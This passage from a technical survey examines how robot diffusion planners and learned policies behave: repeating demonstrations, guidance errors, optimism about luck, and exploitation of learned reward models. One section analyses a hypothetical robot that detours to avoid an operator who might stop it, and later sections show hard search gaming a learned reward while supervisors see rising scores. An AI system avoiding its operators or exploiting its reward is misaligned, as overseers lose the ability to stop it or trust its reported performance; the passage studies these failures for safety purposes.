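To find out what the robots did instead, people watched 381 runs of each model with altered scenes or instructions. π0.5 repeated familiar behavior in 69% of its runs, usually the original task but sometimes another demonstrated task or a blend of two. It did what the change required, or nearly did, in 27% of runs and moved incoherently in 4%. GR00T N1.7 repeated familiar behavior in 73% of runs and met the new requirement in 14%. These figures understate the tendency to repeat familiar behavior, because in some runs that behavior was still correct. When those runs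 are excluded, π0.5 repeated familiar behavior 87% of the time.

Even in its failures, π0.5 adjusted to where objects were instead of blindly replaying a motion. When Chen and colleagues moved a target object by 10 centimeters, the policy usually followed it. They then ran nine tests in which they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, and also shifted the other object 10 centimeters from the requested object's old place. In all nine, the arm followed the wrong object to its shifted position.

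The instruction appears to select a type of trajectory and vision then adjusts the details, so a simple table of recorded motions describes this behavior poorly. Chen and colleagues call the failure to combine the two properly "instruction-action binding". An onlooker could reasonably say that the robot was pursuing the wrong object, and the result would be just as bad for someone who asked for water. But correcting a reach as its target moves shows only that the policy responds to where the object is, much as a thermostat responds to temperature. It doesn't show that the policy chose among plans or predicted what would happen after the grasp.

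#### Changing the internal state

Chen and colleagues also replaced the internal representation of the scene and instruction that π0.5 uses to generate actions. At every decision, they substituted one computed from a different task's instruction and opening image, while the real scene stayed the same. The arm ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of 200 runs without the replacement. A similar swap redirected GR00T N1.7 in 121 of 200 runs.

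So the representation helps cause the choice of target, but not consistently: the swap redirected π0.5 every time for 25 of the 50 task pairs and never for 21. No run of either model completed the substituted task, possibly because the inserted representation was frozen at the other task's first image, which left the policy without a live view of the scene.

Chen and colleagues changed the representation of the task and scene. A policy that uses the task to select a stored type of movement would respond to this swap in the same way, so the result does not show that the network contains a goal. Testing whether the policy chooses actions for their outcomes would require changing only the predicted result of an action, which they did not do.

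#### Why training permits the shortcut

In the fine-tuning data, each instruction usually went with one narrow family of movements. If the instruction $\ell$ nearly determines the movement, ignoring the observation $s$ hardly changes the average direction that flow matching trains the network to output:

$$\mathbb{E}[a-a_0\mid a_u,u,s,\ell] \approx \mathbb{E}[a-a_0\mid a_u,u,k(\ell)],$$

where $k(\ell)$ is the trained instruction most like $\ell$. A network that uses the instruction as a key can therefore fit the demonstrations about as well as one that works out where the requested object is.

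More demonstrations of the same kind don't remove the ambiguity. When Chen and colleagues increased the fine-tuning data from a quarter of the dataset to all of it, success with exchanged objects or new tasks stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on familiar tasks. Brief reinforcement learning on the original tasks raised success during training from about 80% to 88%, but changed the results on exchanged objects and new tasks by no more than four points. Although this was a single training run, it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't make a policy choose actions for their outcomes if the old shortcut still earns the reward.

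Chen and colleagues' remedy is to pair each demonstration with another that has the same instruction but needs a different movement, because the scene is different. The loss adds the errors on both,

$$L(s,\ell,a) + L(s',\ell,a'),$$

so each update pushes the network to use the scene. The difference has to be visible. In one early attempt, they mirrored simulated scenes front to back, but the mirrored scenes looked too much like the originals, and success on familiar tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

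They also tried the method on a real arm, with 400 demonstrations for each policy. The standard policy was trained on demonstrations from one table layout and succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts with objects in new positions. Spreading the demonstrations over four layouts raised success to 30 of 40, and paired training raised it to 35, so most of the gain came from the varied layouts.

Paired training taught the policy to use the distinctions that its data made necessary. In one set of simulated tasks, the standard policy put a bowl in its original place in 29 of 30 runs even when the instruction named a new destination. After paired training, this happened in 3 of 30. But every training instruction in that set mentioned the same bowl, and when Chen and colleagues named a different object, both policies still went for the bowl. The improvement matters to anyone giving the robot instructions, but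 a policy could achieve it by imitating better, without evaluating outcomes.

### Guided planners and larger datasets

The evidence suggests that unguided policies trained on narrow demonstrations repeat them, though flexibly and with visual correction. This evidence is much less informative about a planner with a guide, which searches for high scores outside the network. Suppose the reference distribution contained only 30 recorded motions. The exponential tilt would change their probabilities without adding new motions, so the planner would choose among the 30 by predicted return. The whole system would therefore choose by outcome even though the network was only a lookup table. Diffuser has more to choose from because it can join pieces of different recordings.

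If such a planner had memorized its recordings and could only reproduce them whole, a mistaken reward could make it choose the worst one but could not lead it to a method that no demonstrator had used. How much protection this offers depends on how closely the planner's output matches the recordings when a guide steers it, and none of the experiments above included a guide.

The evidence on larger datasets is mixed. GR00T produced in-between motions in He and colleagues' tests, but GR00T N1.7 reverted to familiar tasks in Chen and colleagues' tests. Both results can be right, because a model could adjust its reach to a cup's position without being able to work out which object to reach for. Chen and colleagues also tested only fine-tuned versions, and narrow fine-tuning may have hidden abilities that the models gained from earlier training.

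GR00T 2's partial success on tasks it had no demonstrations of suggests that newer models do more than replay complete tasks, though that success could still come from combining familiar reaches and grasps. The benefit of varied data also depends on how training uses it. One benchmark's demonstrations already showed the same instructions in different scenes. Pairing those demonstrations during training raised the share of runs in which π0.5 completed five tasks in a row from 58% to 76%.

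### An experiment that could decide

A decisive test would change the outcome of a familiar action while keeping that action available. For example, a robot could deliver a block to a bin by dropping it into one of two chutes. Clear pipes would connect one chute to the bin and the other to a waste box. In every demonstration, the left chute would lead to the bin. Separate recordings, with no delivery task, would show blocks falling through crossed pipes, with the arm using each chute equally often. These recordings would let the policy learn what crossed pipes do without giving it an example of the right choice to copy.

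In the test, researchers would cross the pipes in half of the trials. A policy that repeats the demonstrations would always use the left chute, so it would deliver half of the blocks and score zero on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. A policy that used the correct chute 90% of the time in both arrangements would score 0.368 nats.

A policy could fail either because it has not learned what crossed pipes do or because it does not act on what it has learned. To check, researchers could train a small extra network to predict where the block will land from the policy's internal state and a proposed drop. If its predictions are accurate and the robot still uses the left chute, the information was in the policy's internal state, but the policy did not act on it. Running the test with a few dozen demonstrations, with thousands, and with a pretrained VLA would show whether the behavior changes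 with scale.

With a guided planner, researchers could also keep the camera images the same, swap the predicted landing places of the two drops before the guide scores them, and see whether the arm changes chutes. In an unguided policy, they would first have to find a prediction of the landing place inside the network, then change it without changing the task or the scene. If the arm then switched chutes, that would be strong evidence that the policy had learned from demonstrations alone to choose actions for their outcomes.

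## Errors in guided plans when the reward is correct

A planner that switches chutes when its predicted landing places change is choosing by outcome, but it can still choose badly even when its reward captures exactly what its designer wants. The guide's gradient is only approximate, and it can push a plan into a shape that no robot could follow. When events are partly random, the exponential tilt also causes errors because it favors plans in which the robot gets lucky.

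### What a guide should predict

Early in denoising, a noisy plan could still become many different finished plans, and the guide has to score it anyway. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, derived the correct score. Their derivation starts from the tilted distribution over finished plans, $p(\tau^0)\exp(\alpha\mathcal{J}(\tau^0))/Z$, where the constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Let $q(\tau^i\mid\tau^0)$ be the probability that $i$ rounds of noise turn the finished plan $\tau^0$ into the noisy plan $\tau^i$. Adding up over finished plans and applying Bayes' rule gives

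$$p_\alpha(\tau^i) = \int q(\tau^i\mid\tau^0)\,p(\tau^0)\,\frac{e^{\alpha\mathcal{J}(\tau^0)}}{Z}\,d\tau^0 = \frac{1}{Z}\;p(\tau^i)\;\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\alpha\mathcal{J}(\tau^0)}\mid\tau^i\right].$$

The expectation covers all the finished plans that $\tau^i$ could still become. Taking logarithms and gradients gives

$$\nabla\log p_\alpha(\tau^i) = \nabla\log p(\tau^i) + \nabla\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\alpha\mathcal{J}(\tau^0)}\mid\tau^i\right].$$

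The guide should supply the second term, the gradient of the log of the expected exponentiated return. Diffuser instead trains its guide to predict the finished trajectory's return under a squared-error loss, which is minimized by predicting the average return, $\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{J}(\tau^0)\mid\tau^i]$.

Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and every finished plan returns either 0 or 4. If a small change to the noisy plan raises the chance of a 4 from 1% to 11%, it adds 0.40 to the expected return but 1.50 to the exact score. Raising the chance from 50% to 60% also adds 0.40 to the expected return, but only 0.18 to the exact score. The usual guide therefore pushes too weakly when the chance of a 4 is below about 23% and too strongly when it is above that.

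Choosing a different fixed guidance scale doesn't solve the problem, because the correction needed depends on how likely the partly denoised plan is to turn out good. Matching the exact gradient would require multiplying the guide's gradient by almost 9 when that chance is 1%, and roughly halving it when the chance is 50%. As a result, the planner can miss a rare good plan early on, then keep changing a plan that is already good when few denoising steps remain to repair it.

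Some planners take another shortcut and score the network's prediction of the finished plan. If half of the possible plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the predicted plan is their average, which runs into the obstacle. It gets a bad score even though all the plans it averages are good. Lu and colleagues show that this method is inexact too.

Their own remedy trains the guide by comparison:

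1. Take several finished samples and convert their returns into shares, $e^{\alpha\mathcal{J}_k}/\sum_j e^{\alpha\mathcal{J}_j}$. Two plans with returns of 0 and 4 get shares of about 2% and 98%.
2. Add the same amount of noise to each sample.
3. Have the guide score the noisy samples, and convert its scores into shares in the same way.
4. Adjust the guide so that its shares move closer to the ones from step 1.

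With unlimited data and a large enough network, an unnormalized version of this training gives exactly the right gradient. The version that uses shares is slightly biased with few samples, but Lu and colleagues found it much more stable. In two-dimensional tests, it reproduced the target distribution better than either shortcut, especially at high guidance scales.

### How large the error can get

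Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, call the distance between the exact gradient and the usual guide's gradient the guidance gap. They argue that it can grow with the size of the plan. If a plan consists of $d$ numbers, then for some noisy plan $\tau^i$ the gap is at least

$$\frac{c\,\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{1-\bar a_i}},$$

where $c$ does not depend on $d$. With six numbers per moment, a plan of 96 moments has $d = 576$ and $\sqrt d = 24$. A plan four times as long has $\sqrt d = 48$, so the bound doubles.

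The square root comes from the noise, because a list of $d$ independent random numbers of typical size 1 has a length of about $\sqrt d$. The proof then picks a noisy plan for which the guide's error lines up with that noise. The bound therefore applies to a worst case rather than to every noisy plan, and a planner might never encounter a plan that bad.

The proof also assumes that the possible finished plans form a bell curve of equal width in every direction. In that case, a return that rises at a constant rate across the space of plans produces no gap, because the exact score equals the expected return plus a constant. The bound therefore holds only if the return is curved, as it is when a reward appears only near a goal, although Lee and Choi state it for every return that varies. The theory suggests the gap could be a problem for long plans, but only experiments can show how often it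 matters.

A wrong gradient moves the plan away from the data manifold, an error that Lee and Choi call manifold deviation. Strong safety corrections can also cause this, as they did in SafeDiffuser's maze tests. The resulting plan might pass through a wall or include a step that the robot's motors could not produce.

### Projecting plans back toward the recordings

Lee and Choi's remedy, LoMAP, needs no extra training. After each guided denoising step, the program does the following:

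1. Use the denoising network to predict the finished plan that the noisy plan would lead to.
2. Find the recorded trajectories most similar to that prediction.
3. Add noise to those recordings until they are as noisy as the current plan.
4. Find the main directions in which the noisy recordings vary, keeping enough of them to account for 99% of the variation.
5. Remove any part of the plan that lies outside those directions.

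The last step replaces the plan $\tau$ with $UU^\top\tau$, where the columns of the matrix $U$ are the directions from step 4. For example, if a plan had only two numbers and they always rose and fell together in the recordings, the projection would move a plan at $(3, 1)$ to $(2, 2)$.

In a large simulated maze, Lee and Choi sampled several plans for each pair of start and goal positions, and counted the pair as a failure if any plan went through a wall. With 30 plans per pair, Diffuser failed on 66% of pairs and Diffuser with LoMAP on 38%. A rival method that added the walls to the guide as a penalty failed on 61%.

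But these failures are weak evidence for the guidance gap, because Diffuser uses no return predictor when it receives only a start and a goal. Some of the errors that LoMAP repairs must therefore come from ordinary denoising.

On the simulated walking tasks, which do use a return predictor, LoMAP raised Diffuser's average score over nine datasets from 77.5 to 82.8. Lee and Choi also used the simulator to check where each planned action would have led. With LoMAP, the average squared distance between the planned and actual next states fell on all nine datasets, in one case from 0.829 to 0.506. Repeating this measurement with the guide switched off would show how much of the error comes from guidance.

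The largest gains came in AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze and is rewarded only at the goal. Averaged over four versions of the task, Diffuser scored 13.3 alone and 34.2 with LoMAP. A hierarchical planner, which first generates a series of subgoals and then a short plan to reach each one, scored 55.3 alone and 86.7 with LoMAP. Without LoMAP, many of its subgoal sequences passed through walls. Splitting the task into short plans helped more than adding LoMAP did, and combining the two helped most. This fits the idea that long plans are harder to steer, although short plans are also easier to generate without any steering.

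Lee and Choi acknowledge that LoMAP may restrict new behavior, since it keeps plans close to the recordings. For example, it could remove a feasible shortcut if no recording contains a similar one. They also expect its similarity measure to work less well on camera images.

### Guiding with a model of the robot's motion

Zhang and Guo (2026), in *Diffusion Modulation via Environment Mechanism Modeling for Planning*, judge feasibility by a learned model of what each action does. Their planner, DMEMM, trains a transition model $\hat T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ on the recordings and adds its gradient to the reward's:

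$$g = \sum_t \nabla\hat R(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\sum_t\nabla\log\hat T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Here $\hat R$ is a learned reward model, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the transition term. Suppose the transition model predicts that an action will move a joint to 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but the plan puts the joint at 1.2. The gradient on the planned position is then $(1.0 - 1.2)/0.1^2 = -20$, which pulls the position back toward 1.0. The same term also changes the action so that its predicted result is closer to the planned position.

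Removing transition guidance lowered DMEMM's scores on six walking datasets by 1.1 to 4.4 points. Zhang and Guo also changed how the denoising network is trained, giving more weight to high-return recordings and penalizing plans that broke the transition model or had low predicted reward. Guidance therefore accounts for only part of DMEMM's advantage over Diffuser in the table below, which combines results from both papers.

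| Planner | Walking, average of nine datasets | Large maze, fixed goal | Large maze, changing goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 77.5 | 123.0 | 132.1 |
| Diffuser with LoMAP | 82.8 | 151.9 | 154.7 |
| DMEMM | 87.9 | 153.2 | 159.6 |
| Hierarchical planner | 84.6 | 155.8 | 165.5 |

A transition model can in principle classify a movement as feasible even if no recording contains it, as long as the physics it has learned also applies to that movement. LoMAP is more conservative. But a transition model can be wrong about unfamiliar movements, and the guide might then steer the plan toward one that only looks feasible.

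### Plans that count on luck

The exact score favors noisy plans that could still turn out very well. This makes sense during denoising, because later steps can steer the plan toward the good result. But a guided planner also treats chance events in the world as if denoising could steer them, which it can't.

A recorded trajectory contains the robot's actions and also what happened after each one. Its probability under the reference distribution is therefore a product of two kinds of factor,

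$$p(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

where $\pi$ describes how the demonstrators acted and the last factor how the world responded. Multiplying the whole product by the exponential of the return changes both. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, a tutorial on the framework behind Diffuser, explains that the result amounts to assuming that the robot has some control over the world's responses, and pays a penalty for using it.

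Suppose a robot can have a sure return of 5, or take a gamble that pays 10 one time in ten and loses 10 otherwise. The gamble's average return is −8. If the reference distribution contains the two choices equally often, the tilt at $\alpha = 1$ gives these probabilities:

| Plan | Return | Reference probability | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the sure return | 5 | 50% | 6% |
| Gamble and win | 10 | 5% | 94% |
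| Gamble and lose | −10 | 45% | Practically zero |

A planner that samples from the tilted distribution takes the gamble about 94% of the time. The robot can't control whether it wins, so it loses nine out of ten times that it gambles. Replanning lets it respond only after it has lost.

In Levine's equations, the value of an action is

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[e^{V(s')}\right],$$

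where $V(s')$ is the value of the next state. For the gamble, this comes to $\log(0.1e^{10} + 0.9e^{-10}) \approx 7.7$, which beats the sure 5. The one-in-ten chance of winning costs the plan only $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ units of return, and the likely loss hardly counts. At a guidance scale of $\alpha$ the cost is $(\log 10)/\alpha$, so an engineer who turns up the scale to get higher returns also makes luck cheaper. A more accurate guide would not help, because it would only reproduce the tilted probabilities more faithfully.

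The problem disappears if each action has only one possible result. Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the standard benchmarks for learning from recorded data are mostly like this. High scores on these benchmarks, which include the walking and maze tasks above, are therefore weak evidence of how a planner handles chance. Real settings are less predictable, and an event can be random for the robot just because the robot can't see its cause.

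The tilt affects only events within the plan. If the guide also learns to predict rewards that arrive after the plan's last step, training with squared error makes those predictions average over good and bad luck. Short plans therefore limit this kind of optimism, whatever their effect on feasibility.

### Asking for a high return

Return conditioning has a similar flaw. A model given a high return as input generates the actions that usually preceded high returns in its training data, and some of those actions worked only by luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that more data doesn't help. In its example, a safe action always pays 1, and one of two gambles pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. Because all three actions are equally common in the data, a third of the recordings that earned exactly 1 used that gamble. A model that matches the data perfectly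 therefore takes it a third of the time when asked for 1, and its average return is $\tfrac13(-2.5) + \tfrac23(1) \approx -0.17$.

Villaflor and colleagues tested the problem in a simple driving simulation. A car follows another car, which brakes hard at the last moment in half of the runs and speeds away in the rest, with no advance signal of which it will do. They compared their method with two existing transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Decision Transformer takes a desired return as input and outputs actions. Trajectory Transformer predicts states and actions together and searches for sequences with high predicted returns, so it is more similar to a guided planner.

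| Method | Average return | Runs without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, asked for the highest recorded return | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, asked for the best demonstrator's average | 68.9 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, default search | 58.8 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, more aggressive search | 67.3 | 92% |
| Villaflor and colleagues' method | 78.5 | 100% |
| Best demonstrator | 78.6 | 100% |

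When conditioned on the highest return, Decision Transformer crashed every time the lead car braked. The highest returns in the training data came from runs in which the lead car sped away, and the model drove as if that would always happen. A lower target return prevented the crashes but made the model perform worse than it could have when the road was clear. Villaflor and colleagues could improve the result by tuning the target by hand, but they found the best value arbitrary and expect it to be hard to find in more complex environments.

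More aggressive search raised Trajectory Transformer's average return but also led to occasional crashes, because the planner chose predictions in which both cars continued at full speed. An engineer who looked only at average return would have preferred the more aggressive search.

### Separating actions from chance

Levine's solution is to hold the world's responses fixed and let the reward change only the actions. The value of an action then uses an ordinary average,

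$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V(s')\right],$$

which is −8 for the gamble. With the same equal starting odds, the robot would take the gamble about twice in a million choices.

This is hard to apply to Diffuser because its network generates states and actions together and has no separate part that represents how the world responds. It is easier to apply to a diffusion policy. Lu and colleagues tilt the distribution of actions by each action's expected future return, which averages out luck before the exponential is applied. Their policy averaged 74.7 on the same four versions of AntMaze that Lee and Choi used, but unlike Diffuser, it generates no future states for a supervisor to inspect.

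Transition guidance penalizes unlikely events, so it discourages plans that need a rare success. It does little to discourage plans that risk a rare disaster, because it does not make the planner judge actions by their average reward. In the gambling example, a transition term with $\lambda = 2$ cuts the share of gambles from 94% to 13%. If the gamble instead pays 6 nine times out of ten and loses 100 otherwise, its average is −4.6, but the tilted planner still chooses it over the sure 5 about 71% of the time. The same transition term only lowers this to 66%.

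Villaflor and colleagues train one model of the driver and another of the world. The driver model has a small set of settings that stand for driving styles, and the world model has a small set that stand for events. At every step, the program tries up to 256 combinations and chooses the driving style whose worst predicted result is best. This works well when the car ahead might brake, but the rule can reject an excellent option because of one very unlikely event. It also protects only against events that the world model can generate.

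In a more realistic driving simulator, this method completed 96.3% of routes in a town it had not trained on, compared with 89.0% for Trajectory Transformer. IQL, the RL algorithm that did poorly in Diffuser's mazes, completed 99.0%. Villaflor and colleagues attribute IQL's result to its cautious estimates of future return.

Return-conditioned models need a different fix because the problem lies in the target the engineer sets. Paster and colleagues prove that a model trained this way can reliably achieve a requested result only if knowing that result would not help predict the environment's next response. A high return usually fails this test because it is evidence of good luck.

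Their method, ESPER, first sorts the recordings into groups. It trains the grouping so that a recording's group helps to predict the robot's actions but not the world's responses. It then replaces each recording's return with the group's average, and the model learns to act given that average. In the gambling task, return conditioning earned −0.02 and ESPER earned 1.0, the best possible average. In the board game Connect Four, against an opponent that played partly at random, return conditioning scored 0.80 and ESPER scored 0.99.

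Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, object that ESPER overlooks randomness in the rewards themselves. It can also blend two very different behaviors that happen to have the same average return. Their method replaces the requested return with a learned summary $z$ of the future. Training forbids $z$ from carrying any information about the next reward or state beyond what the history $h_t$ and the current action already reveal:

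$$I(r_t; z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0, \qquad I(s_{t+1}; z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If these conditions hold, the recordings match the real world and training is perfect, then the return predicted for each $z$ equals the average return that the robot will actually get.

Yang and colleagues tested this on a choice between two slot machines, one that pays 90% of the time and one that pays 10%. The demonstrator used the better machine in only 10% of the recordings, so each machine accounted for half of the wins. A return-conditioned model therefore chose between them at random, while their own model almost always chose the better one.

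These experiments used transformers or simple tables of probabilities, so they don't show how often a diffusion planner would make the same mistake. The reasoning also applies to the Decision Diffuser, which learns from recorded trajectories labeled with their returns. Those returns can depend partly on luck, and denoising a whole trajectory at once doesn't remove that luck from the labels.

### An operator on the direct route

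Optimism about chance also affects how a planner responds to people who might stop it. In a hypothetical example, a robot has to deliver a box. On the direct route, an operator stops it half the time, and its return is 0 if stopped and 1 otherwise. A detour avoids the operator and always returns 0.9. In the reference distribution, 10% of plans take the detour.

The direct route returns 0.5 on average, so a system that maximizes expected return always takes the detour. It avoids the operator even though the reward has no term for operators.

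With an exponential tilt of $\alpha = 5$, only about 12% of plans take the detour. Nearly all the others show the robot on the direct route with nobody stopping it. Less than 1% of the direct plans include a stop, although the real chance of one is 50%. A supervisor who looked at these plans before a run would get no warning that half of the direct trips will end early.

The low starting share of detours explains part of this result. If the world's responses were held fixed and everything else stayed the same, the tilt would lead to the detour about 45% of the time. Optimism accounts for the drop from 45% to 12%. Strengthening the guide does not reverse that drop, because no value of $\alpha$ raises the share of detours above about 14%.

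This makes the planner easier to stop, but only because its plans are wrong about how often the operator will stop it. If the operator stopped the robot 999 times in 1,000, the same tilt would take the detour about 90% of the time. The fixes for optimism also make the detour more likely. In this example, averaging over chance raises its share to 45%, and choosing the plan with the best worst case raises it to 100%. An engineer who corrects a planner's optimism may therefore give it a new reason to avoid the operator, unless the engineer also changes how the reward counts a stop.

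## Does staying close to demonstrations protect a planner from a wrong reward?

Fixing a planner's optimism about chance does not help if its reward is wrong. Engineers often train a reward model on people's judgments of recorded behavior, and such a model is most reliable for behavior like the recordings. One possible safeguard is therefore to keep the planner close to its demonstrations, where the learned reward should be accurate. How well this works depends on how hard the planner searches and how "close" is defined. In every case below, the network's weights stay fixed, so any exploitation of the reward comes from planning alone.

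### A score that ranks almost every pair correctly

Suppose one number $x$ describes each plan, such as how much faster than usual the robot moves. Under the reference distribution, $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learned score is $x$, so a faster plan always scores higher. The true return is $x - \tfrac14x^2$, because the robot spills things when it moves very fast.

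An exponential tilt of strength $s$ moves the bell curve to the right by $s$ and leaves its width unchanged. The average of $x$ becomes $s$ and the average of $x^2$ becomes $s^2+1$, so the average learned score rises by $s$ while the true return changes by

$$s - \tfrac14 s^2.$$

The true returns of two plans $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ by $(x_1-x_2)\big(1-\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)\big)$. The learned score therefore ranks them correctly whenever $x_1+x_2<4$.

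| Tilt strength $s$ | Change in learned score | Change in true return | Pairs of tilted plans ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 99.8% |
| 1 | +1 | +0.75 | 92% |
| 2 | +2 | +1 | 50% |
| 4 | +4 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 6 | +6 | −3 | Practically none |

This score looks almost perfect when tested on ordinary plans. At $s=2$, however, it ranks the planner's plans no better than chance, and stronger steering lowers the true return. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) proves that, in general, strengthening a tilt raises the average true return exactly when true and learned returns are positively correlated among the tilted plans.

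The KL divergence between the shifted and original bell curves is $s^2/2$. Writing $d$ for its square root, the change in true return becomes

$$\sqrt2\,d - \tfrac12 d^2.$$

The gain grows in proportion to $d$ and the loss in proportion to $d^2$. The best distance is about 1.41, and at 2.83 the loss cancels the gain. So staying close protects the planner in this example, but only if someone knows what distance to stop at. The learned score can't be used to find that distance because it keeps rising as $d$ grows.

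### Searching against human preferences

Bakshi and Bose measured the effect on simulated robots. Their planner is MPPI, a sampling method and not a diffusion model. It stays near its demonstrations by starting from a "cloned" policy, one trained to imitate recorded behavior:

1. Work out what the cloned policy would do over the next 20 steps.
2. Make 256 copies of that plan and add random noise to the actions in each.
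3. Simulate every copy and add up its learned reward, giving a score $\hat J$.
4. Weight each copy in proportion to $\exp(\hat J/\lambda)$.
5. Execute the first action of the weighted average, then start again.

The temperature $\lambda$ is the reciprocal of a guidance scale, so a low temperature means hard search. Bakshi and Bose call $\lambda = 3$ gentle and $\lambda = 0.01$ hard. They simulated the plans with the true physics, so that errors in predicting motion could not explain the failures.

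The reward models were small networks trained on pairs of clips. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers one clip is a logistic function of the difference between the clips' total rewards. Crowd workers had compared 2,000 pairs for a running robot ("cheetah") and a hopping one, and their choices agreed with the true ranking on 73% and 64% of pairs, respectively. For a robot arm that opens a drawer or slides a plate, a program judged the pairs and was right on 86% to 88% of them. Bakshi and Bose also judged some pairs themselves, without seeing the true returns. One of them judged 300 drawer pairs, called 55 ties, and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the rest.

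| Average true return | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels | Cheetah, crowd labels | Hopper, crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no planning | 898 | 898 | 1,111 | 412 | 502 |
| Hard search, true reward | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 | 980 | 396 |
| Gentle search, learned reward | 707 | 851 | 950 | 480 | 468 |
| Hard search, learned reward | 504 | 216 | 436 | 262 | 356 |
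| Calibrated search (explained below) | 840 | 852 | 959 | 357 | 539 |

The cloned policy opened the drawer every time. With hard search, the robot opened it in 11 of 20 runs using synthetic labels and in none using human labels. In one recorded episode, the robot lifted its hand into a part of the workspace absent from the training data. In another, with human labels, it pulled at the air about 10 centimeters short of the handle.

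Hard search with the true reward did better than the cloned policy everywhere except on the hopper, so search itself is not the main cause of the problem. The hopper's problem was its planning horizon, since a 20-step score doesn't count a later fall.

More labels helped on the drawer task but not on the plate task. With 2,000 synthetic pairs, hard search reached a return of 948 on the drawer but only 319 on the plate. Search also helped at every label budget on a third arm task, opening a window, where it raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392. On that task, the added noise did little harm to the plans, and picking the better-scoring ones more than made up for it.

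Bakshi and Bose tested whether the result depended on their setup. When they replaced the true physics with a learned model of motion, harder search still cut the drawer return from 842 to 650. A reward model that scored camera images did worse than one that used positions directly, and with the image-based model the drawer opened in 1 of 10 runs.

They also tested best-of-$N$ selection, in which the program makes $N$ noisy copies of the cloned policy's action and executes the one with the highest score. A single noisy action earned 755 on the drawer and 878 on the plate. With a reward model trained on 500 synthetic pairs, choosing among 16 lowered these to 530 and 375. With 2,000 pairs, selection beat the single noisy action at every $N$ they tried.

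### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

Engineers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out of training before they use it. The model trained on human drawer labels had the highest score on this test, 97%, but gave the worst results when used for planning.

The undecided pairs seem to explain much of this. When Bakshi and Bose replaced the human judgments on all 300 pairs with the true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It did equally well after they dropped 55 pairs at random, but it never opened the drawer after they dropped the 55 pairs that the person had found too close to call, even with the remaining pairs in true order. A planner compares many slightly different versions of one plan, so it depends on the order of close pairs, which are the pairs people give the least information about.

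Held-out tests can also mislead because they use recorded data instead of the planner's own proposals. The reward model trained on 500 synthetic drawer labels had a held-out accuracy of 88%, but its scores for the planner's proposals correlated only 0.07 with their true returns. The hopper's reward model had a correlation of 0.08 on recorded data but 0.66 on the planner's proposals. The correlation on the proposals predicted how quickly search would start to help or hurt, and was unrelated to the held-out results.

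A supervisor should therefore test a reward model on plans the planner generates, including those from hard search. Watching the score during operation is a weaker check. On the drawer with synthetic labels, the learned score of the executed episode rose as its true return fell, so a supervisor who saw only the score would have thought the robot was improving. With human labels, and on the plate, the learned score of the executed episode fell too. Bakshi and Bose interpret this as the planner repeatedly choosing plans that looked good by chance, then replanning and choosing others, so the robot never achieved the high scores predicted for those plans. A growing gap between the predicted and achieved scores could reveal this second pattern but not the first.

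### How far a planner can safely search

Bakshi and Bose also ask how much improvement a planner can guarantee if it knows only the typical size of its reward model's errors. Let $q$ be the distribution of proposals and $p$ the distribution after search. The factor $w$ is how many times more likely a plan has become, and

$$\chi^2(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[(w-1)^2\big]$$

measures how far the search has moved. If the errors have standard deviation $\sigma$ across the proposals, then

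$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \text{learned gain} - \sigma\sqrt{\chi^2(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

No better bound is possible from this information, since the errors might be largest on exactly the plans that search favors.

In the speed example, the error is $x^2/4$, which has a standard deviation of about 0.35. A tilt of strength 1 has a learned gain of 1. The bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.54, and the actual gain is 0.75. Strength 2 gives the largest true gain, but the bound doesn't guarantee any gain there, because $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ has grown from 1.3 to 7.3.

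Putting all the weight on the best of 256 proposals makes $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ about 16. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top score is about 2.8 standard deviations above average, so the guarantee disappears once the spread of the errors exceeds about 18% of the spread of the scores. Taking more samples makes this worse, because the penalty grows with $\sqrt N$ while the top score grows roughly with $\sqrt{\log N}$.

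The best rule under this bound increases a plan's weight linearly with its score, instead of exponentially, and gives low-scoring plans no weight. It searches until $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}=\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is at least as large as the spread of the scores, it doesn't search.

To estimate $\sigma$, an evaluator picks the better proposal in each of 100 pairs generated by the planner. If the reward model's ranking matches the evaluator's on a share $c$ of the pairs, the estimated correlation is $\hat\rho = \sin\big(\pi(c-\tfrac12)\big)$, and the rule sets $\sigma$ to $\sqrt{1-\hat\rho^2}$ times the spread of the scores. For example, 75% agreement gives a correlation of 0.71 and sets $\sigma$ to 71% of the spread. At 50% agreement or less, the planner stops searching.

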